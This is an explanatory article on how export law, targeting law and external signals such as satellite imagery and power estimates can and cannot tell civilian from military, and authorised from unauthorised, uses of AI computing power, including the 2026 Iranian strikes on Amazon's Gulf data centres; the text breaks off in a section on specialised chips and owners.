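# Telling civilian from military, and authorised from unauthorised, uses of computing power

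## Computing power and the kinds of work it does

Computing power, or compute, is the capacity of chips to perform calculations, though either term can also mean the amount of calculation they have performed. Governments have come to treat it as a strategic good because the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems need a great deal of it and armed forces want those systems. Export laws and proposals for international agreements on AI therefore try to separate civilian uses from military ones, and authorised uses from unauthorised ones. A use is authorised if whoever has authority over the chips, such as an exporting state, a regulator or the owner, permits it. The two distinctions are independent, since an army may hold a valid licence for its chips and a shop may run smuggled ones. Both are hard to judge from outside the building that houses the chips, partly because of the hardware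 itself.

### From the chip to the data centre

An AI chip is a processor built to do many simple calculations in parallel. Most AI chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which manufacturers first developed for drawing images, a task that repeats the same small calculation for millions of pixels. Google makes its own variety, the Tensor Processing Unit. A server is a single computer, often with four or eight AI chips inside, alongside memory, network ports and one or two ordinary processors that manage the work. A cluster is a group of servers on a network fast enough for them to share one job. A data centre is the building that houses the servers, with its power supply and cooling.

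*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), a study of what cloud companies could do for AI regulation, says that the data centres behind advanced models contain tens of thousands of AI chips. The largest sites have since grown to hundreds of thousands. Much smaller groups of the same chips do ordinary work. *Double-edged tech*, a brief from about 2024 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, reports that several American universities had 100 to 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips for academic research. It adds that InfiniBand, a networking technology common in AI clusters, also moves data around company databases.

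A chip will run any program compiled for it. A programmer writes the program in a language people can read, and a compiler translates it into the chip's instructions, which are simple steps such as fetching two numbers from memory, multiplying them, adding the product to a running total and storing the result. An instruction to multiply doesn't specify what the numbers represent. They could be the brightness of pixels in a hospital scan or a drone video.

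This generality is a design choice. Chips can be built to compute only one function, as those that mine bitcoin are. But AI methods change quickly, and a chip that could run only this year's models would soon be hard to sell. Manufacturers therefore have a strong commercial reason to keep AI chips programmable.

### Training, inference and work that is not AI

A chip's workload is the job it is running. Training is the workload that creates or changes an AI model. A model consists of a list of numbers, called parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to produce an output. Training adjusts the parameters until the outputs are good.

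A model with one parameter, *w*, is enough to show the steps. The model multiplies its input by *w*. Suppose *w* starts at 0.5, and in the training data an input of 2 should give 3.

- **Forward pass.** The chip computes the output: 0.5 × 2 = 1. The error is 1 − 3 = −2.
- **Backward pass.** The chip computes how the squared error would change if *w* changed. That slope is 2 × (−2) × 2 = −8. It is negative, so a larger *w* would do better.
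- **Parameter update.** The chip moves *w* a small way against the slope. With a step size of 0.05, the new *w* is 0.5 − 0.05 × (−8) = 0.9.

On the next forward pass the output is 1.8, which is closer to 3. Training a large model repeats this cycle for billions of parameters at once, over trillions of words of text. Usually each chip works on a share of the data or of the model, and the chips have to combine their results before the next update, so in a big training run thousands of them exchange data for weeks or months.

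The same example serves to explain the unit in which engineers and regulators count this work. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real numbers. The forward pass above took one multiplication, the error one subtraction, the slope two multiplications, and the update one multiplication and one subtraction: 6 FLOP in all. For large language models there is a rule of thumb that arrives, more or less by accident, at the same figure. Each parameter costs about 6 FLOP for every token (a word or piece of a word) of training text, 2 in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. A model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text therefore needs about

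6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

FLOP measures an amount of work and is often confused with FLOP per second, which measures speed. Nvidia's H100 can do at most about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on the 16-bit numbers common in AI. If it sustains 40 per cent of that, a good rate in practice, one chip needs 300,000 seconds, or about three and a half days, to do a job of about 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. A hundred chips would need 50 minutes if they lost no time exchanging data. The 1.2 × 10²⁰ total would be the same whether the text being processed was recipes or artillery manuals.

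Inference means running a finished model to produce outputs. It needs only the forward pass and leaves the parameters unchanged. For the model above, a 500-token answer takes about 2 × 10⁹ × 500 = 10¹² FLOP. That is a few thousandths of a second of arithmetic for the same chip, though fetching the parameters from memory makes the real time longer. Each request is tiny, so the load comes from the number of requests. Because users' questions are independent of one another, small groups of servers can answer them separately, with less traffic across the whole cluster than training needs. Training and inference now overlap, however. In reinforcement learning, now a large part of how developers train models, the model first generates many attempts at a task, which is inference, and the developer's software then grades the attempts and updates the parameters.

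AI chips also do work unrelated to AI. A conventional weather simulation divides the atmosphere into cells and computes how air, heat and moisture pass between neighbouring cells, a few minutes of weather at a time. The same approach, with other equations, gives the airflow around a lorry or a missile. Rendering software traces rays of light through an imaginary scene to make the frames of a film. Cryptocurrency miners make enormous numbers of guesses at a numerical puzzle, and they bought GPUs in bulk to mine Ethereum until it abandoned mining in 2022.

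These workloads differ physically. Many simulations need 64-bit numbers, while AI can use 16 bits or fewer, and mining involves almost no arithmetic on real numbers. Workload classification uses differences like these to infer the kind of computation from measurements such as power draw. But training, inference and simulation all have both civilian and military customers, so knowing the kind of computation isn't enough to determine its purpose.

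### What the law means by dual-use

The legal term for such goods is "dual-use items", which Regulation 2021/821 (European Union, 2021) defines as items, including software and technology, "which can be used for both civil and military ...". The definition also includes anything that can be used to design, make or deliver nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. It depends on what an item *can* do, so a server used only to recommend shoes is as much a dual-use item as an identical one at an air base. The label identifies goods that may need a licence before they cross a border, but it doesn't distinguish between those two servers.

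The regulation also defines "military end-use", but narrowly. It means building the goods into items on a member state's military list, using them as equipment to develop, produce or maintain such items, or using unfinished products in a plant that makes such items. The definition applies to goods outside the EU's common control list when the buyer's country is under an arms embargo. It is plainly aimed at factories and weapon parts, and an army that plans its supply convoys on rented servers does not fit easily into any of the three categories.

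The EU builds most of its list on agreements between larger groups of states, and the main one for conventional arms and related technology is the Wassenaar Arrangement. NTI's *Wassenaar Arrangement* recounts that the 17 members of COCOM, the Western body that restricted technology sales to the Soviet bloc during the Cold War, began negotiating a successor in 1993, and that the new organisation came into being by consensus in December 1995. CFG takes its definition of dual-use from Wassenaar, and like the EU's, it means usable for both civilian and military purposes. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Initial Elements* (2012), a text the members first adopted in 1996, gives their reason for controlling such goods. They undertake to ensure that transfers "do not contribute to the development or enhancement of military capabilities" that would undermine regional and international security.

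These lists were not written for general-purpose AI computing. Wassenaar has long controlled fast computers, but it measures how fast they do arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more. That measure suits supercomputers that simulate physics, but gives little indication of the power of a chip that is best at 16-bit or 8-bit work. CFG surveyed the field in about 2024 and found no widely accepted multilateral framework that explicitly classed AI computing resources as dual-use. The controls that existed came from individual governments, above all the United States, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022.

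Wassenaar itself has changed little since then. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025) reports updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater lights that members now think have "no military significance". It mentions no changes for AI chips. The 42 participating states include the United States and Russia but not China, and any one of them can block a new entry. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

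The European dual-use list now names some advanced computing chips that the wider agreement from which it takes most of its entries does not yet cover. According to the University of Liège (2025), the 2025 update included some technologies on which the multilateral groups could not reach unanimity but which the EU's own members endorsed. Such items carry numbers in a "500" series, and Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*, a law firm's summary, includes advanced computing circuits among the additions. In September 2026 the Commission added further advanced computing chips, including some with one or more digital processing units, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The change took effect on 20 November, and AEB's *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters, lists the new circuits under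 entry 3A501, whose number places it in the 500 series.

### Where the chip is, who uses it and what for

Control lists were developed for goods that had to be shipped to be useful, but computing power can be used remotely. Heim and colleagues describe how AI developers often rent a large cluster because building one is so expensive. They rent it from a cloud provider, a company that owns the machines and sells access to them. The customer logs in over the internet and runs its own programs. CFG gives the example of OpenAI, which trained its models on Microsoft's machines.

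The parties to this arrangement can be in different countries. A company in Singapore can own servers in Malaysia and rent them to a developer in Shenzhen, who builds a model and sells access to a ministry in a fourth country. No chip crosses a border after the first delivery. The US Commerce Department extended its licensing to part of this trade only on 19 November 2026, with the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

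It helps to split the question "who has the chips?" into three, as Avellar (2026) does in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, a paper for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. End location is where a chip is, and checking it means making sure the chip stays in a place the exporting state has approved. End user is who acquires or gains access to the computing power, and so who benefits. End use is what the computing power is for. Applications for EU export licences already cover all three. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls*, the EU's official summary of its regulation, lists the country of destination, the end user and the end use among the facts an applicant must supply.

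A chip's location may be authorised when its user or purpose is not. For example, a chip may sit in its approved rack in Malaysia while an unapproved customer uses it from abroad. An approved customer may also use it for a forbidden purpose without moving it.

Suppose two neighbouring halls on an industrial estate have the same model of server, the same number of chips and the same electricity bill. A retailer rents one. It trains a model on past purchases, then runs it to suggest products to shoppers and to predict which warehouses will run out of which goods. An army rents the other. It trains a model on aerial photographs, then runs it to pick out vehicles. It also predicts which depots will run out of which spare parts, using software much like the retailer's. Both halls do training and inference, and their end location is practically the same. The lease identifies the end users, provided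 that each tenant is who it claims to be and lets nobody else use the machines. As for end use, the army's spare-parts forecast is computationally closer to the retailer's stock forecast than to the army's own work on photographs.

Regulators already have to make this kind of distinction. The November rule requires a licence when an overseas data centre supplies significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, but the Bureau of Industry and Security exempts "commercial recommender systems" of the kind online retailers run. The same servers could switch from running a recommender to running a different model within a day.

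## What makes a use civilian, military, authorised or unauthorised

Since a use of computing power can be military or civilian whether or not anyone has authorised it, there are four combinations.

| | Authorised | Unauthorised |
|---|---|---|
| **Military** | An army analyses satellite images on imported chips, under an export licence that allows defence work. | A weapons laboratory does the same analysis on chips it rents through a shell company, without the licence that the exporting state requires. |
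| **Civilian** | A retailer runs a shopping recommender of the kind the November 2026 US rule exempts. | A translation company trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, under an agreement that caps training runs at 10²⁵. |

The cap in the last cell is imaginary. The company's total comes from the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so 100 billion parameters and 20 trillion tokens make 6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An inspector could prove the breach by counting operations, without learning that the model does translation. But an inspector who knew that the army and the weapons laboratory were both doing military work would still have to see the paperwork to tell which was breaking the law.

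Whether a use is authorised can be easier to check than whether it is military, because rule-makers can tie permission to something measurable, such as a place or an amount of computation. Whether a use is military can depend on an army's intentions, which rule-makers cannot redefine to make them easier to observe.

### Who gives permission

Several authorities can set rules on how the same chips are used. The exporting state may attach conditions to the sale, and the state where the data centre stands has its own laws. States may also be bound by an agreement. The cloud provider sets terms of service, and so does the developer of any model the customer runs.

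A government and a cloud provider don't always agree on whether a use is authorised. In October 2025 Microsoft cut off Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, from its Azure cloud. The Israeli military had reportedly been using Azure machines in the Netherlands to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls and run an OpenAI language model, as Klaudia Klonowska and Michael Schmitt recount in Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. The work was plainly military and presumably had the Israeli government's approval, but it lost Microsoft's permission.

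A similar dispute arose in the United States in early 2026, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to give the Department of War unrestricted use of them (Moffet and Travers, 2026, *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*). The government then classed the company as a "supply chain risk". Even so, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth intended to keep Claude in military systems for up to six months, and Klonowska and Schmitt cite reports that it stayed in use during the war with Iran.

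Armies have internal rules too. The United States requires its military's cloud contractors to store data inside the country, unless the data is kept on military premises or an "appropriate official" approves another location. An American officer who put such data on a commercial server in Dubai without that approval would be running a military workload that the American military had not authorised. The word "authorised" is therefore unclear unless the speaker says who gave the authorisation.

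### Three tests of "military"

People who call a use military may mean any of three things. Under a user test, a use is military if armed forces, or people working for them, run the workload or receive its results. Under a purpose test, it is military if whoever ordered the work meant it for a military task. Under an effect test, it is military if the result makes an armed force better at fighting, whatever anyone intended. Export law relies mainly on the user and purpose tests. Kolja Brockmann of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that software's end use or end user can bring it under export controls even if it is on no control list.

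The definitions give different answers when a company trains a general-purpose model commercially and an army later adopts it. The Intercept (2026) reports that Anthropic built Claude partly with 500,000 chips in an $11 billion Amazon data centre in Indiana, and that the US military reportedly used Claude to speed up its airstrikes on Iran. The user test classes the training as civilian and the military's queries as military. The purpose test gives the same result less clearly, because Anthropic wanted defence customers among others, though hoping to sell to an army is weaker evidence of a military purpose than building a model for one. The effect test classes the training as military too, but nobody could have established that during the training.

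A weather simulation that serves both farmers and a navy is harder to divide, because a single calculation produces the winds, temperatures and wave heights that a farmer uses to plan a harvest and an admiral uses to plan a landing. If a civilian weather service runs it, the simulation is civilian under the user test when "user" means whoever runs the machine, but both civilian and military when it means everyone who reads the forecast. Under the purpose test, the simulation has no separate military purpose if the service would have run exactly the same one without the navy. An extra, finer-grained run over one strait at the navy's request would have a military purpose. Under the effect test, the whole forecast is military as soon as it helps the navy, and by that standard hardly any good public forecast would be civilian.

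The user test works fairly well at a university cluster shared with a defence laboratory. The university has to give each group an account to share out the machine, so it can sort most jobs by who submitted them. A doctoral student on a defence grant who models airflow over a wing is harder to classify. The student's account is civilian, but the purpose of the work depends on the terms of the grant, and the results, if published, may help any air force that reads them. No single label fits the whole cluster, because a rule that applied one would either treat every biologist on it as a military user or overlook the laboratory.

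A server that changes tenants every hour can have 24 users and 24 purposes in a day, and an inspector sees only the use under way during the visit. An hour spent adjusting a drone maker's model may matter for years after the lease ends. The tenant also doesn't have to return to the same machine. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the London defence institute, points out that cloud workloads can move more or less seamlessly between regions and buildings.

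A workable definition has to apply to a particular computing job at a particular time, because the same chips or building can run many different jobs. Purpose is probably closest to what most people mean by "military", but it is hard to observe. The user's identity is easier to check, but an army can use a front company. An opponent may care most about the effect, but this often becomes clear only after the computation has finished.

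### When the purpose comes after the computation

For the training of general-purpose models, the difficulty goes beyond observation. The argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A developer finishes training a model before its users have settled what to do with it.
2. The finished model is a file, and anyone who has the file can run it on other chips in another country. At two bytes per parameter, the translation company's model takes up 200 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.
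3. Under the purpose test, work is military only if somebody intends a military task for it.
4. Therefore, while the training chips are running, there may not yet be any military purpose to find.

Better instruments would not help with this, because even an inspector with all the code and a complete log of the chips' activity couldn't find an intention that nobody had formed.

But the premises don't always hold. Developers often keep training a model after its release, and a developer that signs a defence contract in March and trains an update in April knows at least one of its customers. Copying is also less of a problem when the developer keeps the model on servers it controls, because later users have to use those servers, where somebody could in principle check what they do. The argument also covers only training. When an army sends a finished model a question about a target, the purpose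 is already military when the chips compute the answer.

More generally, developers often reveal a purpose early, through the materials they choose. Brockmann describes how people select, label and add to raw data with a goal in view, so the training data carries a "growing degree of intentionality". Many arms producers label their own data or commission a proprietary set, which makes the resulting model easier to classify. A collection of infrared photographs sorted by type of tank has few civilian explanations. Code can be just as revealing, for example if it formats a model's output for a missile's guidance computer. A contract may also name a defence ministry before training starts.

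The reply works well for models built to do one job. SIPRI concedes in its analysis that the reply works much less well for data sets and models that companies design for many applications and sell off the shelf, which may still end up in military systems. Basic machine-learning algorithms are usually too general to reveal anything about their intended use. The reply therefore leaves out large general-purpose models, whose training takes the most computing power. Even where the evidence exists, it is in data sets, source code and paper records, so an inspector allowed to examine only the chips will miss it.

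### Data centres as military objectives

Military lawyers have long had to decide when objects that serve both civilians and armed forces, such as bridges and power stations, count as military. Their test is in Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. An object is a military objective, and so open to attack, if it makes an effective contribution to military action "by [its] nature, location, purpose or use" and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. The United States, Israel and Iran have not joined the protocol, but the same definition binds them as customary law.

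Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target*, a primer from July 2026, defines the terms. Nature means an inherent military character, such as a warplane's, which civilian infrastructure cannot have. Location covers a bridge whose loss would cut off enemy supplies, or a data centre inside a military base. Use means the object's current function. Purpose means what the enemy intends to do with the object later. The attacker needs reliable evidence of that intention, and the mere possibility that the enemy could convert the object to military use isn't enough.

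The advantage must be concrete and military, so hurting the enemy's economy or frightening its population doesn't count. An object becomes civilian again once its military use has ended and there is no good reason to expect more. If the attacker is in doubt, the prevailing view is that the object counts as civilian.

Article 52(2) thus combines elements of purpose and effect, and gives the user's identity little weight by itself. Klonowska and Schmitt give the example of a data centre that only stores personnel records for the park rangers of the US Army Corps of Engineers. The customer belongs to the army, but the records contribute nothing to military action. The civilian share of the work does not affect an object's status either. A power station that supplies a command post can be a military objective even if nearly all its electricity goes to homes. Permission is also irrelevant, because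 an unlicensed targeting system contributes to military action as much as a licensed one.

States disagree about how wide the effect may be. The US government counts objects that help an enemy's "war-sustaining" capability, which would include oil exports that pay for the war. Most states reject this, and the primer objects that the same logic could cover nearly every productive activity in a country at war. A data centre that hosts profitable online shops could easily qualify.

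The law is stricter about timing. Klonowska and Schmitt write that a data centre doesn't qualify as a military target merely because developers once trained a model there that was later used in war. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a visiting professor at Harvard Law School, applied the same reasoning to the Indiana site for The Intercept. The test is how the facility is being used at the time of the attack. If developers were then fine-tuning the model for military operations, for instance to improve how it classifies objects, the site could become a target.

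### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began attacking Iran, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centres in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services. Another strike landed near a third of the company's data centres, in Bahrain, and damaged it. Iranian state television said that the Revolutionary Guard had acted to find out what part the data centres played in the enemy's military and intelligence work.

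Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, reports that another attack damaged an Oracle data centre in Dubai about a month later, and that Iran then declared eighteen technology companies legitimate targets. In July the Revolutionary Guard said it had hit Amazon's central data infrastructure in Bahrain, with cruise missiles according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*. Amazon's Bahrain region had gone completely offline in April. If it was still offline in July, the military advantage of hitting it again is hard to see. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that AWS announced on 15 September that it could not recover data held only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had already moved elsewhere.

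Very little is public about military work at these sites. DefenseScoop's *Commercial data centers emerge as targets in modern warfare* says Bahrain had moved about 85 per cent of its government data to the AWS region there, and the UAE sites had served government, finance and logistics customers. An AWS spokesperson did not directly answer the reporter's question about whether the three facilities held any US government or military work. Sean Gorman, an Air Force contractor, told the outlet that AWS keeps classified and sensitive operations in the United States, but that contractors' data and non-operational data could have been in the Gulf. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, found no public information that could settle whether the sites were contributing directly to military operations.

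Klonowska and Schmitt add that armed forces want computing power close to where they fight, because data takes time to travel. If any armed forces did use the Gulf sites, they were therefore more likely to be running AI there than storing files.

Moffet and Travers, lawyers at Queen's University Belfast, concluded that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes. Klonowska and Schmitt concluded that the strikes broke the ban on attacking civilian objects if no armed force was using the data centres or was almost certain to use them. They also stress that an attacker has to establish what a target is before attacking it. The RUSI paper considers it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether US or Israeli military workloads were there. Iran's apparent failure to verify its targets seems the stronger ground against it, because that ground would still hold if a military tenant were later discovered.

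Even if there was such a tenant and Iran had good evidence of it, lawyers would disagree about the rest of the building. In the American and Israeli view, the whole data centre becomes a military objective, and the attacker need not count damage to the civilian servers inside. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that the attacker must weigh that damage against the military gain and avoid it where feasible. Lost data, such as the files Amazon could not recover, should also count if data is an "object" in law, but that is unsettled.

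They also disagree about backups. Klonowska and Schmitt think that destroying one site still gives a definite but limited advantage if the army keeps copies elsewhere. UNIDIR says the assessment must not depend on backups. In the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy accept that the advantage may disappear when the same data or computing power is available elsewhere. On their view, a server might not be a lawful target, even while the army is using it, if the army could rent a replacement within minutes.

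Alcala and Nasu are more permissive about purpose, arguing that a data centre may qualify as a military objective before any armed force uses it. A contract for military use can be sufficient evidence of the enemy's intent, and servers with specific capabilities that suit a military interest could qualify too. Klonowska and Schmitt say that a company's contract with the military isn't enough, because the particular building must be serving the military or be certain to do so. The disagreement matters for AI chips because nearly all of them could serve an army. If capability were enough, the test for targeting would be close to the export lists' definition of dual-use, and the shop's servers would qualify along with the air base's. Alcala and Nasu warn against presuming that any data centre is a target, and require a good-faith assessment of the circumstances each time.

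Moffet and Travers want states to house military computing in separate buildings, as part of their duty to protect civilians from attack. South Korea already has a dedicated centre for sensitive defence documents and operational plans. Israel has argued that commercial clouds give it storage and advanced chips it couldn't get from state-owned data centres alone.

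## What chip counts, locations and power supply show, and what they cannot

As long as armies rent servers in commercial buildings, an outsider who wants to know what a data centre is for has to begin with external signals, which can be observed without access to the machines. These include the buildings, cooling equipment, power supply and chip sales records. They support fairly good estimates of how much computing power a large site has, but reveal much less about who is using it and why.

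### From cooling fans to computing capacity

Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI, runs a public database of the largest AI data centres. Its *Methodology* explains how staff estimate the number of chips at a site from satellite photographs. Chips turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so a site's cooling equipment gives a rough idea of its power. In 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, an Epoch researcher says the group often has little direct information about a site's power, and that cooling is a useful clue.

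The researchers first have to find the site. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county for freshly cleared land, then compared the new buildings with an Amazon site they already knew in Indiana. Three features together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory: cooling units around the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation. The calculation then has four steps.

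1. **Cooling units to cooling capacity.** An analyst counts the units and their fans. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area into a capacity. One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each, for which the model gives 210.5 megawatts (MW) in total. A permit states the towers' water flow, which converts to about 212 MW.
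2. **Cooling capacity to IT power.** IT power is the electricity that the computing equipment itself can draw. The cooling plant also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, so the analyst divides by a "cooling overhead". At a Google site, Epoch assumes that the whole facility needs 1.2 times the IT power at its peak. The overhead must then lie between 1 and 1.2, which puts the Omaha building's IT power between about 175 and 210 MW.
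3. **IT power to chips.** The analyst divides the IT power by the power of one chip, plus its share of everything else in the servers and the network. Epoch usually infers the type of chip from what the site's owner had acquired about three months earlier.
4. **Chips to computing capacity.** The number of chips times the peak speed of each gives the site's FLOP per second. Epoch counts operations on 8-bit numbers, of which an H100 can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ per second, about twice its 16-bit speed. Dividing a site's total by that figure gives its size in "H100-equivalents".

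Manufacturers' specifications suggest that a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double the model's figure, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch hasn't seen errors that large in practice. Where its staff had another estimate for comparison, the model's result was between 77 and 118 per cent of it, but they had tuned the model on the same reference data, so the comparison slightly overstates its accuracy. Further analysis suggested that 80 per cent of the IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value is therefore usually between 71 and 140 MW.

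Estimates of a data centre's power based on its cooling equipment can be far off if the equipment is misidentified. Epoch's staff first mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, although one can hold tens of thousands of AI chips.

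Estimating a site's computing capacity from its power supply adds further error, because some chips compute much more per watt than others. Epoch AI lists Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, as the largest by IT power, at 1,037 MW, but only the third largest by computing capacity, at 818,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has 1.1 million H100-equivalents on 946 MW, about 50% more per watt. An estimate that used the exact power but assumed the wrong chips could easily be off by that much.

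On 3 December 2026 Epoch estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval from 30 to 79 per cent. That is well above the 15 per cent of AI chips that *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites from Epoch's earlier work. Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find data centres above about 10 MW reliably, but think they may miss smaller ones. Epoch used sales records to trace a larger share of chips, 15.7 million of 20.2 million, to the companies that owned them. The owners of hundreds of thousands of the rest, possibly millions, are unknown.

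### Two data centres from above

In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz doubted that satellite images would be much use for tracking the spread of computing power, arguing that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption were hard to determine from an image. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a think tank that also uses such images to study nuclear sites, has since partly replied. Its *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares pictures of two data centres with public statements about them.

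One site is in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, where a company called Khazna planned 20 halls of 5 MW each. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and an image from the day before shows the outline of the site and disturbed earth. On 21 April 2025 it announced that the steel structures were complete. In an image from 3 April, however, parts of the foundations were still missing, and the steel frame seems to have neared completion only in August. FAS acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something different by "steel structures". The company first promised to open by the third quarter of 2025, and later gave December 2026 as the end of the initial phase.

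The other site is Colossus, xAI's first data centre in Memphis. The local utility had published the capacity of one substation there, 8 MW, and the planned capacity of another, 150 MW. A third was about as large as the second, which suggested another 150 MW, and the utility's later announcement roughly confirmed this. Epoch's cooling model gave a range of about 200 to 500 MW for the site, and the published figure was 300 MW.

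Aerial photographs of Colossus also exposed a permit breach. According to FAS, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines, but the photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, the company began to remove the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October showed 12. Local residents could prove the breach by counting, because the permits limited the number of turbines, which are large and stand in the open.

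Heim and Pilz now look too pessimistic about power, at least for large sites. They were more accurate about chips, since Epoch identifies chip types mainly from ownership records. FAS concludes that imagery "cannot be used to see the internal activity" of data centres, so it does not show what they compute.

Heat and movement can show whether the machines are running. In the satellite imagery in Epoch AI's *Meta Eagle Mountain*, coloured smears on the cooling fans show that they were spinning, and cars stood at the entrances. Thermal images are more direct evidence. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* describes one that SatVu, a London company, took of a cryptocurrency mine in Rockdale, Texas, to advertise a service for watching data centres. Its newer satellite, in orbit since March 2026, can resolve details of about 3.5 metres. The amount of heat does not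 distinguish mining from AI, however, because a megawatt of either gives off the same amount.

### What 100 megawatts can do in 90 days

Suppose an analyst estimates that a data centre has 100 MW of IT power, about the capacity Khazna planned for Ajman, and that its chips draw 700 W each, as H100s do. Epoch's combined overhead for the rest of the servers and the network is 1.74, so each chip accounts for 700 × 1.74 = 1,218 W. (Epoch works out the overhead of Nvidia's servers separately from their data sheets, so a hall of real H100s might hold fewer.) The number of chips is

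100,000,000 / 1,218 ≈ 82,000.

Each can do 1.979 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. If the operator keeps them at 40 per cent of that for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the site performs

82,000 × (1.979 × 10¹⁵) × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 in either direction, which alone widens this estimate to between 3.6 and 7.1 × 10²⁶. The 40 per cent figure is also an assumption. Epoch finds that large AI data centres draw 60 to 80 per cent of their power capacity on average, and the cooling equipment shows only the capacity.

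This total could equally come from a single large training run or a commercial chatbot. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, it is enough to train a model with 2 trillion parameters on 42 trillion tokens. A 500-token answer from the same model takes 2 × (2 × 10¹²) × 500 = 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, so the site could produce about 250 billion answers in 90 days, or 2.8 billion a day. A real service would produce fewer, because it also has to process the questions and rarely keeps its chips so busy.

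Or the chatbot company might use 90 per cent of the site while a defence ministry rents the rest. The ministry's share comes to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to train a model of 400 billion parameters on 21 trillion tokens. That is four times the translation company's hypothetical training run. But the estimate of the site's total, which is based on its power supply, may be out by 40 per cent, so even an analyst who had every commercial customer's bill couldn't find the ministry's 10 per cent by subtraction.

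The ministry could also do the same work in its own 10 MW building, which is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect.

### Why the same signals fit different uses

The example is one case of a general argument.

1. AI chips are general-purpose. The chips that run a shop's recommender can run a targeting model without any change to the equipment.
2. External signals depend on what equipment is installed and how hard it is working. The content of the work has no effect on the size of a substation.
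3. Users can be remote, so the place where the chips stand need not reveal who benefits from them.
4. A civilian use and a military use can therefore produce the same signals, and an observer who has only those signals can't tell which of the two is going on.

A standard rule of probability makes the conclusion more exact. An observer starts with some odds that a site is military and then sees a signal. The new odds are

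odds after = odds before × (chance of the signal if military / chance of the signal if civilian).

If a retailer and an army run neighbouring data halls with the same cooling plant, an observer is equally likely to see that plant at either hall. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and seeing the plant, even in a sharper image, doesn't change the observer's odds that a hall is military.

The second premise is the easiest to attack, because different kinds of computation make a chip's power draw vary in different patterns. Fine-grained measurements on a chip can detect these patterns, but an observer outside the facility sees at best the total for thousands of chips, possibly serving many customers. Even a clear pattern would indicate only the kind of computation, not its purpose.

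A data centre's chip count, location and power supply don't always show who is using it or for what. Epoch AI says that even after a perfect analysis of a data centre, its researchers sometimes don't know who uses it or how much of it each user has. Which developer rents which site is often secret. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power, 199,000 H100-equivalents and four types of chip, but marks the user, Google DeepMind, as "speculative". If the user is uncertain even at a site with a well-known owner, it will be harder to identify at a data centre that changes tenants. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which might be running cloud services for an American company or training models for an intermediary with ties to China.

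### Specialised chips, fences and owners

An observer may have more than a site's fans to judge it by, such as what kind of chips it has, whose land it stands on, who owns it and how heavily it is guarded. The fraction in the formula could be far from 1 for each of these.

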